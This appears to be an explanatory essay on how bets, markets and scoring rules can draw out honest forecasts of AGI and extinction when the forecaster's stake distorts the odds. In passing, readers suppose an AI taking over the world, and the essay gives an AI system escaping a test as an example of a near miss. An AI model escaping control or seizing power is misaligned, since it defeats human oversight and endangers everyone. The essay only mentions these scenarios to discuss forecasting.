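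One reader asked what he would gain by winning, since nobody would care about the bet after AGI. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that their milestones fell well short of AGI. Another reader complained about the delay. Someone who set aside $1,500 until 2030 could gain at most 33%, or less than 4% a year.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, at least two years before the first deadline. Their opponents had been right about the milestones, but Barnett still didn't accept the forecast in the original post. He had moved his median date for AI that does very well in college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically changes human life from about 2070 to 2047. He kept the second date that late partly because he thought regulation or war could cause long delays.

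He also decided that he had chosen the milestones badly. Anyone can score 25% on MMLU by guessing. When he finally read the MATH problems, he estimated that about 80% of them required only routine calculation. Some incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS. He still felt confident about only one of the seven milestones, the dishwashing robot.

Dangerous AI could also arrive without the milestones. Several readers thought an AI might take over the world without being able to wash dishes or drive. Someone who had bet on a robot would then lose despite being right about the danger.

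Joshua Fox's post *Bets on an Extreme Future* proposes betting on later opinions instead of technical milestones, by forecasting how people will bet when they are closer to the event. This brings the payment forward, but if the later bettors have a low *k*, a good forecast of their odds will include its effect. A survey avoids that problem, and one suggestion in the discussion of the post was to ask 20 chosen people in 2040 which kind of AGI they expected first. The bettors would then be predicting those people's opinions, which could be wrong.

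### Paying in shares or computing power

Fox has also bet with Hanson on which kind of AGI will come to dominate humans first. Hanson wins if it is closely based on copies of human brains, and Fox wins if it isn't. The loser will owe the value, at that time, of $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 when they made the bet.

Suppose one unit of a settlement asset buys *a* times as much if the event happens as it would otherwise. If both sides put up units of that asset instead of dollars, the formula for the accepted odds becomes

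*q* / (1 − *q*) = *ak* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *q* is now a fraction of a unit. Karl expects AGI to raise his consumption tenfold. If the asset also rises tenfold and his γ is 1, *ak* is 10 × 0.1, or 1, and his odds match his belief. If his γ is 2, *k* is 0.01 and *ak* is still only 0.1. A belief of 50% then produces a price of 9%, which is better than the 1% he would pay in dollars but still far too low. The asset would have to rise a hundredfold to remove the distortion.

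An index fund would probably rise less than the consumption of the people who gain most from AGI. If the bet pays in shares of the fund and the fund triples, Karl's *k* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and his price for an event he thinks is 50% likely rises from 9% to 23%, which is closer to his belief. But the translator already has a *k* of 2 because she expects to lose income. Paying in the fund raises it to 6 and moves her price from 67% to 86%, which is further from her belief.

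Shares in AI companies might rise further if AGI arrived and fall if it didn't, which would increase *a*. But a rival company might earn the profits instead, a risk that an index fund spreads across many companies.

Payment in computing power might be more direct, but its value depends heavily on how the contract measures it. An hour on a particular chip could become nearly worthless as newer chips replaced it, or very valuable if software running on that chip could do a person's job. A fixed share of the world's computing power wouldn't lose value simply because chips improved, and it might suit a donor who wants influence after AGI. But the losing side would have to own that share to hand it over.

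Whatever *k* is, shares and funds have the advantage that they can earn a return while the bettors wait, if both sides deposit them at the start. None of these assets would make Ruth bet on extinction, because *k* is then zero, and multiplying it by any rise in the asset still gives zero.

The fund in Hanson and Fox's bet matters less than the condition that neither of them can win until AGI has arrived. If money will then be worth a tenth as much to Fox whichever kind of AGI it is, his possible gain and loss shrink equally, and the odds he accepts match his belief. This works only if he expects to be about equally well off under either kind. The bet also gives no information about when AGI will arrive, or whether it will.

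### Why insurance on US debt pays in euros

Investors who insure against a government default prefer to be paid in a foreign currency, because a default could sharply reduce the value of the country's own currency. They buy a credit default swap, a contract in which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller covers the loss on a government bond after a default. *What Does the CDS Market Imply for a U.S. Default?* (2023), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that most swaps on US debt are in euros, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) reports that these are also the most actively traded. Swaps on Japanese debt are in dollars, according to FXStreet's *Great Graphic* (2017).

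The UCLA Anderson Review explains that the difference in premium between contracts in two currencies reflects how far traders expect one currency to fall in a default. Suppose they expect the dollar to lose 20% of its value against the euro. A euro would then buy 25% more dollars than before, so *a* is 1.25 for someone who counts in dollars. As with the dollar and yen tickets, the same beliefs could imply a default probability of 4% when calculated from euro contracts and about 3.2% when calculated from dollar ones.

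Other terms can change the premium just as much. Insurance against a US default lets buyers settle with the cheapest eligible bond, so it pays more when that bond's price is lower. In May 2023, while Congress was arguing over the limit on government borrowing, a year's insurance cost 1.77% of the sum insured, more than twice its cost during similar disputes in 2011 and 2013. The cheapest bond was a low-interest one from 2020 that had fallen to about 55 cents on the dollar, so a default would have paid about 45 cents. In the earlier disputes, the cheapest bonds had lost at most about 20% of their value. The Chicago economists therefore calculated a default probability of only about 4% in 2023 (1.77/45), compared with a peak of 6% in 2011.

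Even the 4% is probably too high, because a US default would hurt the sellers' other investments, which puts their *k* above 1 in any currency. The calculation also assumes that the sellers could still pay after a default.

The market is also small. Benzoni and Wernick (2025), in *The 2025 U.S. Debt Limit through the Lens of Financial Markets*, put the default probability at 1.1% in May 2025, but they describe long periods between debt-limit disputes with hardly any trading.

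### Tickets to a refuge

A contract could provide something that helps its owner survive a disaster, instead of paying money afterwards. In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson imagines a shelter in a mine with years of food and power. Its residents would include forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. It would open every six months to take in supplies and new people. Organisers would auction tickets for the amateurs' places years in advance, and buyers could trade them.

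The last owner of a refuge ticket has a reason to want it, unlike the last owner of an ordinary contract on extinction. She moves into the refuge before any disaster, and if one happens during her stay, the staff seal the doors with her inside.

The price of a refuge ticket would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. To correct for this, Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* proposes building an equally basic resort near each refuge and selling tickets to both. The two would differ mainly in protection from disaster, so the number of resort tickets people would trade for one refuge ticket would measure the danger they saw. He estimates that a $2 million shelter could house 36 people for four years, at under $14,000 per person per year.

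For example, suppose a week at the resort costs $500. A buyer sees a one in 10,000 chance of disaster that week and thinks the refuge would raise her chance of surviving it from 25% to 75%. Her overall risk of death would fall by one in 20,000. If she would pay $500 for that reduction, a refuge ticket is worth $1,000 to her, or two resort tickets. It would be worth three resort tickets if she came to think a disaster twice as likely or the refuge twice as beneficial, or if she were willing to pay twice as much for the same reduction in risk.

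Traders could also buy tickets that are valid only under certain conditions. Hanson's examples include a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia, and the start of a programme to alter the climate. If refuge tickets trade for fewer resort tickets with the climate programme than without it, traders would seem to think the programme made a disaster less likely. Nobody needs to know exactly how much people value survival to make this comparison, as long as they value it equally in both cases.

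One reader objected that the people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson replied that prices can be useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour the tickets. The risk of confiscation would bias a comparison between two policies only if traders thought one policy made confiscation more likely. That seems right for a climate programme, but it is less convincing for a diplomatic crisis. Hanson would sell several tickets for each place, ranked by priority, in case some holders couldn't reach the refuge in time.

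Ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost, so someone would have to subsidise the refuges for the information and protection they provided. More fundamentally, as Fox notes, tickets can reveal only the risk of disasters in which shelters help. If Ruth thinks a hostile AI would kill people in mines too, she will pay no more for the refuge than for the resort.

### Betting on near misses

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI and extinction risk, doubted that refuge tickets would solve the main problem. Because a bet on a catastrophe makes money only if the catastrophe happens, traders who overestimate the danger gradually lose money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster, and perhaps not even then. He proposed a market in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident with nuclear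 or biological material.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, but a trader thinks the chance is 0.1%. After thirty years, there is a 74% chance that it hasn't happened and he has lost nothing. If near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, about thirty will have happened when he expected three, so he will have lost money betting on them or changed his mind. People survive near misses with their savings and banks intact, so *k* for a near miss is usually close to 1.

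But a forecaster then has to convert near misses into a probability of catastrophe, and even a market that forecasts near misses perfectly can't supply the conversion rate. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal said that other fields see one accident for every 100 to 400 near misses. At those rates, ten near misses would imply a 2.5% to 10% chance of an accident, but the rate for AI could be quite different.

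The bettors would also need to agree on what counts as a near miss. One reader listed the Cuban missile crisis, the 1983 false alarm that a Soviet officer declined to report, and several other nuclear incidents, and asked which ones Armstrong would include. If an AI system escaped from a test, for example, the bettors might disagree about whether it was a near miss or just a badly designed test. Governments and laboratories may also keep the worst cases secret, and Armstrong agreed that near misses involving hostile AI would be very hard to find.

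A contract could also cover a disaster that most people would survive. A participant in a later discussion offered to bet that AI would cause more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people by 2050, or about 80 deaths at today's population. The winner could spend the money, but that many deaths could come from faulty cars or medical errors, which would be weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

### Betting on protective policies

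In 2026, Simon Lermen, another AI safety researcher, proposed that people who fear extinction should bet on the passage of measures that would make survival more likely. His examples were a US moratorium on data centres, a US-China agreement on advanced AI, and a federal AI safety law. They would collect their winnings if the measure passed, when they expected to live longer, and lose money if it failed, when they expected to have less time to spend it.

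Suppose Ruth gives a moratorium a 20% chance. She thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and money will be useful to her only if she survives. Her *k* for the moratorium is 0.9/0.3, or 3. She will pay up to 0.6/1.4, or about 43 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if it passes. Someone with a *k* of 1 can sell her the contract for 30 cents. He expects a profit and she expects to be better off, although both give the moratorium a 20% chance.

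As Lermen noted, the seller doesn't need any opinion about extinction. This makes it much easier for Ruth to find someone to bet with, but it also makes the price a worse forecast of the policy. If everyone gives the moratorium a 20% chance, and half of the market's risk tolerance belongs to people like Ruth, the price will be about 30 cents. A company that relied on this price when deciding whether to build a data centre would overestimate the chance of a ban.

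An observer also could not tell from the bet how likely Ruth thinks extinction is. Even an observer who knew that she gave the moratorium a 20% chance could calculate only that she thinks survival is three times as likely with it as without it. She would pay the same 43 cents if she gave survival a 9% chance with the moratorium and a 3% chance without it.

One reader replied that money might be most useful when policies are only partly successful. If governments did everything necessary, a donor would have little risk left to reduce, and if they did nothing, the situation might be hopeless. If they passed a weak law or narrowly failed to pass a good one, further work could change the outcome. Lermen said he had been thinking mainly of what people could buy for themselves. Another reader pointed out that very good policy might make money less important even for that purpose, by leading to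 safe and powerful AI.

Suppose a donor sees a 50% chance that nothing passes, a 30% chance of a weak law and a 20% chance of a strong treaty. She thinks a dollar would do four times as much good after the weak law as in the other two cases. For a contract that pays $1 if either measure passes, her *k* is 2.8, so she will pay up to 74 cents even though she thinks the chance of a payout is 50%. For a contract on the strong treaty alone, her *k* is about 0.47, so she will pay only up to 11 cents even though she thinks the chance is 20%. She might therefore bet on one protective measure and against a better one, even though she hopes for both.

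### Comparing the designs

None of these designs produces a probability of extinction by itself. A prepaid bet comes closer, but it relies on the pessimist to repay. For AGI, betting on an early milestone is probably most practical if both sides also state how likely they think AGI would be once the milestone is reached.

| Design | What it corrects | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Early milestone | The winner collects before AGI changes what money is worth | The milestone and AGI can arrive without each other |
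| Index funds, AI shares or computing power | Some of the fall in *k* from abundance, and the lack of a return on deposits | Makes the odds of people who lose income less accurate, and doesn't help with extinction |
| Bet on which kind of AGI comes first | Any change in the value of money that both kinds would cause | Reveals nothing about when AGI will arrive |
| Foreign currency | Losses from a collapse of the local currency | The seller may be unable to pay, and *k* may still be above 1 |
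| Refuge tickets | The owner receives protection, so money needn't be useful after the disaster | Covers only disasters in which shelters work, and needs a subsidy |
| Near misses | Traders can learn from repeated events that they survive | Nobody knows how many near misses there are per catastrophe |
| Protective policy | Gives pessimists a bet that pays when they expect to survive | Biases the forecast of the policy and doesn't reveal the chance of extinction |

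## Can payment rules recover the true probability despite the stake?

Someone who pays for forecasts can change the formula that turns a forecast into a payment while keeping the same event and currency. Economists have proposed many such formulas. Some correct for the forecaster's stake, and others pay her before the event can change what money is worth.

### Paying in lottery tickets

Under the quadratic scoring rule, a report of 75% earns about 94 cents if the event happens and 44 cents if it doesn't. A payer who uses lottery tickets would instead give the forecaster a 94% or a 44% chance of winning a fixed prize, such as $1,000. She then ends up with either $1,000 or nothing, and her report affects only her chance of winning. However much she dislikes risk, she does best by maximizing that chance, which means reporting honestly.

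Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an earlier result that lotteries over fixed prizes can reveal a forecaster's exact probability even when the payer knows little about her attitude to risk. With a fixed sum for each outcome, the payer can generally learn only whether she thinks the event is more likely than not.

But the $1,000 prize is worth only a tenth as much to Karl if AGI has arrived, so his best report is still 9%, as it was with small cash payments. He accepts a lower chance of winning if AGI arrives in exchange for a higher chance if it doesn't. Kadane and colleagues found the same limit for lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, so paying in tickets doesn't remove Kadane and Winkler's condition that the expert must have no other stake.

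### When the payer knows the stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback if the mayor books it.

Suppose the mayor books the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 40%, and the kickback is $20. She pays the forecaster by a quadratic rule with a top payment of $100. Even a forecaster who is certain it will stay dry would report just over 40%, because the lie costs him $16 and earns him $20. Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*, which sets the payment so that it and the forecaster's private gain add up to a proper score. Here, the mayor would subtract $20 from the payment for any report above 40%.

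The mayor has to know the size of the kickback. If it is really $22, the forecaster still gains $2 by persuading her to book the hall, and he will do so whenever he thinks the chance of rain is above about 26%. Boutilier shows how to limit both the misreporting and the harm to the mayor's decision when she knows the forecaster's stake only roughly.

His forecaster cares what the mayor decides. An AI safety campaigner would be in the same position if a government planned to act on her forecast. Karl's problem is different because the event changes what his payment is worth, so a payer would have to multiply the payment instead of subtracting from it. If a payment is worth a tenth as much to Karl when AGI arrives (*k* = 0.1), the payer can pay him ten times as much in that case, and he will report honestly.

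The table shows what people who believe AGI has a 50% chance would report under that tenfold rule:

| Forecaster's actual *k* | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 (the translator) | 95% |

A rule that corrects Karl's answer makes the translator's much worse, so the payer needs to know each person's *k*. She can't simply ask Karl, because he would have a reason to name a very low *k* and collect a larger multiple.

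### Inferring the stake from other choices

*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) proposes two kinds of procedure for a payer who can't see how the event would change the forecaster's wealth. The first assumes that there is a limit to how much good or harm money can do. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) takes a similar approach for people when how much they value money depends on the event.

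An extra $1,000 matters little to Karl once he is rich, but the difference between an immense fortune and total ruin would matter to him with or without AGI. If that difference is equally large in both cases, the odds he accepts approach his belief as the sums grow large enough to outweigh his stake. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, points out that the payer must either spend an extreme amount or use imaginary money. Karni acknowledged the difficulty at the time and saw no alternative.

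Jaffray and Karni's second procedure first works out the hidden wealth, then corrects for it. An observer could do this by offering Karl some gambles that take place only if AGI arrives and others that take place only if it doesn't. If he has $100,000 and a γ of 1, he will accept an even chance of losing $50,000 only if he could otherwise gain at least $100,000. If he has $1 million, about $52,600 is enough. An observer who knows his γ could therefore calculate his wealth in each case, and from that his *k*.

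This takes a lot of data, and Tsakas objects that in most interesting cases the stake isn't just a hidden sum of money. Karl would also have to know how he would treat a $50,000 gamble if he were a millionaire in an economy he has never seen.

Hanson's proposed lottery insurance game aims to recover only the information behind a person's belief, not the belief itself. Before anyone learns anything relevant, the participants insure themselves against the event. If they reason perfectly and reach an equilibrium, they will afterwards treat lottery tickets as if a prize were equally valuable whether or not the event happens, and as if they had all started from the same known probability. If that probability is 20% and Karl then receives evidence that doubles the odds, he reports 33%, whatever his *k*. For AGI, though, there is no agreed starting probability, and people have long had relevant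 information.

### Asking about something the forecaster doesn't care about

In Tsakas's main example, a man is paralysed, and his wife privately believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed, so an observer concludes that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. She won't pay more because a dollar would do her 81 times as much good if he recovered and could enjoy it with her. She believes the odds of recovery are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 81 gives the 9 to 1 odds that the observer infers.

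No rule that pays only according to whether the husband recovers can fix this. A woman who believed 90% and valued money equally in both cases would choose the same report as his wife from any menu, so at least one of the two would be misreporting.

Tsakas's way out is to add a second uncertain fact, which he calls a *proxy*. Say the husband enters a drug trial without knowing it, and his wife knows he has an equal chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. The experimenter asks her two questions:

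- If he recovers, how likely is it that he received the drug?
- If he remains paralysed, how likely is it that he received the drug?

The experimenter pays for the first answer only if the husband recovers and for the second only if he doesn't. Within each question, money is worth the same to his wife whichever treatment he had, so the factor of 81 cancels and an ordinary lottery rule is enough.

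Let μ be the chance she would give him of recovering on the placebo, and ν the chance on the drug. Her first answer should be ν/(ν + μ) and her second (1 − ν)/(2 − ν − μ). If she answers 75% and 43.75%, the only solution is μ = 10% and ν = 30%. A placebo doesn't affect his chance of recovery, so μ is also her original belief about his recovery.

The method formally requires that everyone know the odds of the proxy, that one result of the proxy leave the original belief unchanged, and that the proxy be related to the event. The wife also mustn't care which treatment her husband had once she knows how he is. This condition would fail if the drug had nasty side effects. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics. The observer still relies on an assumption that can't be proved, but can choose a proxy that makes it plausible.

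AGI has no equivalent of a drug trial, but another of Tsakas's proxies might suit it. In that example, the wife hears that a doctor has predicted recovery and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan. Similarly, an experimenter could show Karl a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2035 and tell him that it is equally likely to have come from an excellent forecaster or to be a guess. Suppose a forecast he knew came from the excellent forecaster would raise his belief from 50% to 80%. He should then say there is a 62% chance that the forecast came from the excellent forecaster if AGI arrives by 2035, and a 29% chance if it does not.

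However, a small mistake in Karl's answer causes a much larger error in the calculated belief. If he said 57% instead of 62%, the observer would calculate 65% instead of 50%. To answer, Karl has to imagine that AGI has arrived and then judge who wrote a note years earlier, which few people could do to within a few percentage points. I would therefore trust the method more as a proof that the problem has a solution than as a way to survey forecasters.

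### Finding the direction of the error

A simpler test, from Tsakas (2021), *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows only whether a report is too high or too low. The experimenter first collects an ordinary report, paid in lottery tickets, and then offers a choice between two coin tosses. The tosses involve the same prize and an action that makes the event more likely, such as donating to a candidate's campaign when the forecast is about an election.

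- In the *risky* toss, heads brings both the prize and the donation, and tails brings neither.
- In the *hedging* toss, heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the donation.

Both tosses give the forecaster a 50% chance of the prize and a 50% chance of the donation, so how much she likes the candidate doesn't affect her choice. The tosses differ only in whether the prize comes together with a better chance of victory. If money is worth more to her after a victory, she will choose the risky toss, and her report was too high. If she chooses the hedging toss, it was too low, and if she is indifferent, it was honest. A researcher could use this to test whether Democrats and Republicans really disagree about who will win or only exaggerate.

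For AGI, Karl should choose the hedging toss and the translator should choose the risky one. But an experimenter's donation to an AI company would hardly change the chance of AGI, so both would be nearly indifferent between the tosses. An action that changed the chance enough to make the choice clear would be reckless to take for an experiment.

### Why these corrections fail for extinction

A payment after extinction is worth nothing to Ruth, so whatever she believes, she reports the probability that pays the most if humanity survives. Multiplying the extinction payment doesn't change this, and neither does replacing it with lottery tickets or an immense fortune.

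Of the proxy method's two questions, a payer can still ask Ruth what she would believe about the proxy if humanity survived, but not what she would believe if it didn't. Suppose a fair coin secretly decided whether governments adopted a safety measure. Her answer would show only how many times likelier she thinks survival is with the measure than without it, which is also the most that her bet on a moratorium could show. To recover her original belief, the payer would also need to know how many percentage points she thinks the measure adds to the chance of survival, and she has no more reason to report that honestly than to report the original belief.

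The test with two coin tosses could show that Ruth's report is too low, but an observer who knows that *k* is 0 for extinction already knows this.

### Predicting other forecasters

A payer can avoid this problem by paying next week. Karl isn't yet rich and Ruth is still alive, so money is worth the same to them whatever will happen in 2035. But nobody knows the right answer yet, so the payer has to compare the forecast with something other than the outcome.

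Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams and pay each person more the closer she comes to predicting the other team's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

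Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can produce more than one stable answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Each answer is stable because nobody gains by changing theirs once the others have settled on it. But 500 million becomes the only stable answer if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, all three expect serious work to lead to the same figure, and the prize is large enough to make the work worthwhile.

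Private information causes another problem, because a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

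The researchers tested the method in two studies. In the first, they randomly assigned people to be rewarded for predicting other forecasters' estimates, to be rewarded for accuracy, or to forecast with neither incentive, using questions whose answers they could check. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. In the second study, teams of superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged on a ranking of the policies that the researchers think looks sensible in hindsight.

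The first result is more impressive, because the payments in the second study rewarded agreement whether or not the ranking was right. Neither study gave some participants a stake and tested whether reciprocal scoring removed its effect. In theory it should remove the effect, as long as each person expects the other team to report what it believes. But if Karl expects the other team to report 9% out of habit, he should report 9% too, whatever he believes.

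Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of extinction in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). When organisers ask a question that will take decades to settle, they would also ask each team to predict the other's answer and score that prediction within days. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest between specialists and superforecasters, used reciprocal scoring this way.

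The forecasts from that contest also show how much the best-paid answer depends on which group people have to predict. Specialists gave a median 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, and superforecasters gave about 2%. A specialist who agreed with her own group and understood the other would earn the most by answering 12% if she had to match specialists and 2% if she had to match superforecasters, and the payer could not learn her own view from either answer.

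### Bayesian truth serum

In the economist Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, each person answers a question and estimates what share of people will give each answer. The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to its typical predicted share. The second part rewards accurate predictions of those shares.

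Suppose a survey asks whether the chance of human extinction by 2100 is above 5%. If 40% say yes but respondents typically predicted that 25% would, everyone who said yes scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and everyone who said no scores ln(60/75), or −0.22.

Honest answers earn the highest expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Ruth would say yes, so she expects more people to say yes than a sceptic does. She therefore expects yes to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, which makes yes her best answer. This requires a large group whose members started with the same expectations about the spread of opinion and differ only in what they have learned since. Members of a campaign group and employees of an AI company may not meet these conditions.

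A related method, *choice-matching*, scores each person partly on the predictions of everyone who gave the same answer. Someone who gives a false answer ties her score to the predictions of people whose view of the world she doesn't share. Karger and colleagues cite both methods, along with a 2017 study in which Bayesian truth serum led people to answer online surveys more honestly.

Truth serum has an advantage over reciprocal scoring for anyone who wants Ruth's own opinion, because she can earn the most without abandoning a minority view. But it rewards her for sincerely reporting the opinion she already holds, however little thought she has given it. She also has to trust the formula, since few people could check that honesty maximises their score.

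### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters report one after another. After each report, the market has some chance of closing. All but a few participants then receive a payment that depends on how close their forecast was to the final one. If the final forecast is *r*, a person who reported *q* scores

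*r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*)

She does best by reporting the value she expects *r* to have. The final forecaster will have seen everyone's reports, including hers, and may have other information. If Karl thinks AGI has a 50% chance, he should expect a better-informed person to say 50% on average. If he expected that person to say 60% on average, he should already have moved to 60%.

That reasoning holds only if the later forecasters are honest and use information well. If Karl expects the last one to be overconfident or to repeat a fashionable view, his best report shifts in the same direction. Closing at a random time at least prevents people from knowing who will be last.

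A simpler idea is to run an ordinary prediction market and settle it at its final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble, because nothing outside the trading gives the contract a value. The survey also discusses a 2019 market on whether scientific results would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers settled the market at its final prices, which turned out to be right about 75% of the outcomes. That accuracy isn't evidence for the idea, because the traders expected the replications to decide their winnings.

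### Asking the survivors

The Manifold market *If humanity survives this century* will close in 2100, when a panel of experts is due to estimate how likely survival was as of January 2024. As in some other Manifold markets on extinction, traders must wait decades and can collect only if humanity survives, whether they gave a high estimate or a low one.

The experts will know that humanity survived, which should make survival seem more likely to them than it did in 2024. To correct for this, the market's creator asks them for two numbers, alpha and beta, which work like counts of past successes and failures. The implied chance of survival is alpha / (alpha + beta). The creator subtracts one from alpha to remove the success that the experts witnessed. If the experts choose an alpha of 3 and a beta of 1, the estimate falls from 75% to 67%.

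The correction is right if the panel has learned nothing except that humanity survived, but by 2100 it will probably know much more. Suppose Ruth thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Her overall estimate of survival is then 50%. If humanity survives, there is a 90% chance that AI was easy to control. A panel that had learned AI was easy to control might choose 90 and 10, and subtracting one from the 90 would barely change its estimate. Ruth should therefore expect the panel's corrected estimate to average about 82% if humanity survives, even though she now gives survival only a 50% chance.

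### When everyone makes the same mistake

If both teams in a reciprocal contest rely on the same bad argument, their forecasts agree and everyone earns a high score. Someone who spots the flaw loses money by saying so unless she can persuade the other team before it answers. The same is true in a self-resolving market if she doesn't expect later forecasters to listen to her.

Suppose a quadratic version pays up to $1 and the team's median probability of extinction is 2%. A person who believes 10% loses less than a cent by reporting her own view, and honesty or stubbornness might easily outweigh that. Someone who believes 50% loses 23 cents. The payment therefore gives the strongest incentive to misreport to those who disagree most with the group, and they may include people like Ruth, whose beliefs the payer most wants to learn.

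Forecasters can eventually discover an error they share about an ordinary question. For example, those who underestimated AI's progress on a mathematics test can see the result and adjust. But nobody could learn from an error about extinction after it happened, and each year that humanity survives is only weak evidence against even a substantial risk.

Karger and colleagues partly accept this objection. Their 2022 proposal treats agreement among forecasters as an imperfect substitute for accuracy, and combines it with questions about early warning signs, which events will settle within a few years. They would also choose people with accurate forecasting records. This makes careless errors less likely, but a good record on elections and economic growth may be weak evidence of how well a person can judge an unprecedented technology. A scoring rule that only compares forecasters with one another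 could not show whether the specialists or the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were closer to the truth about AI.
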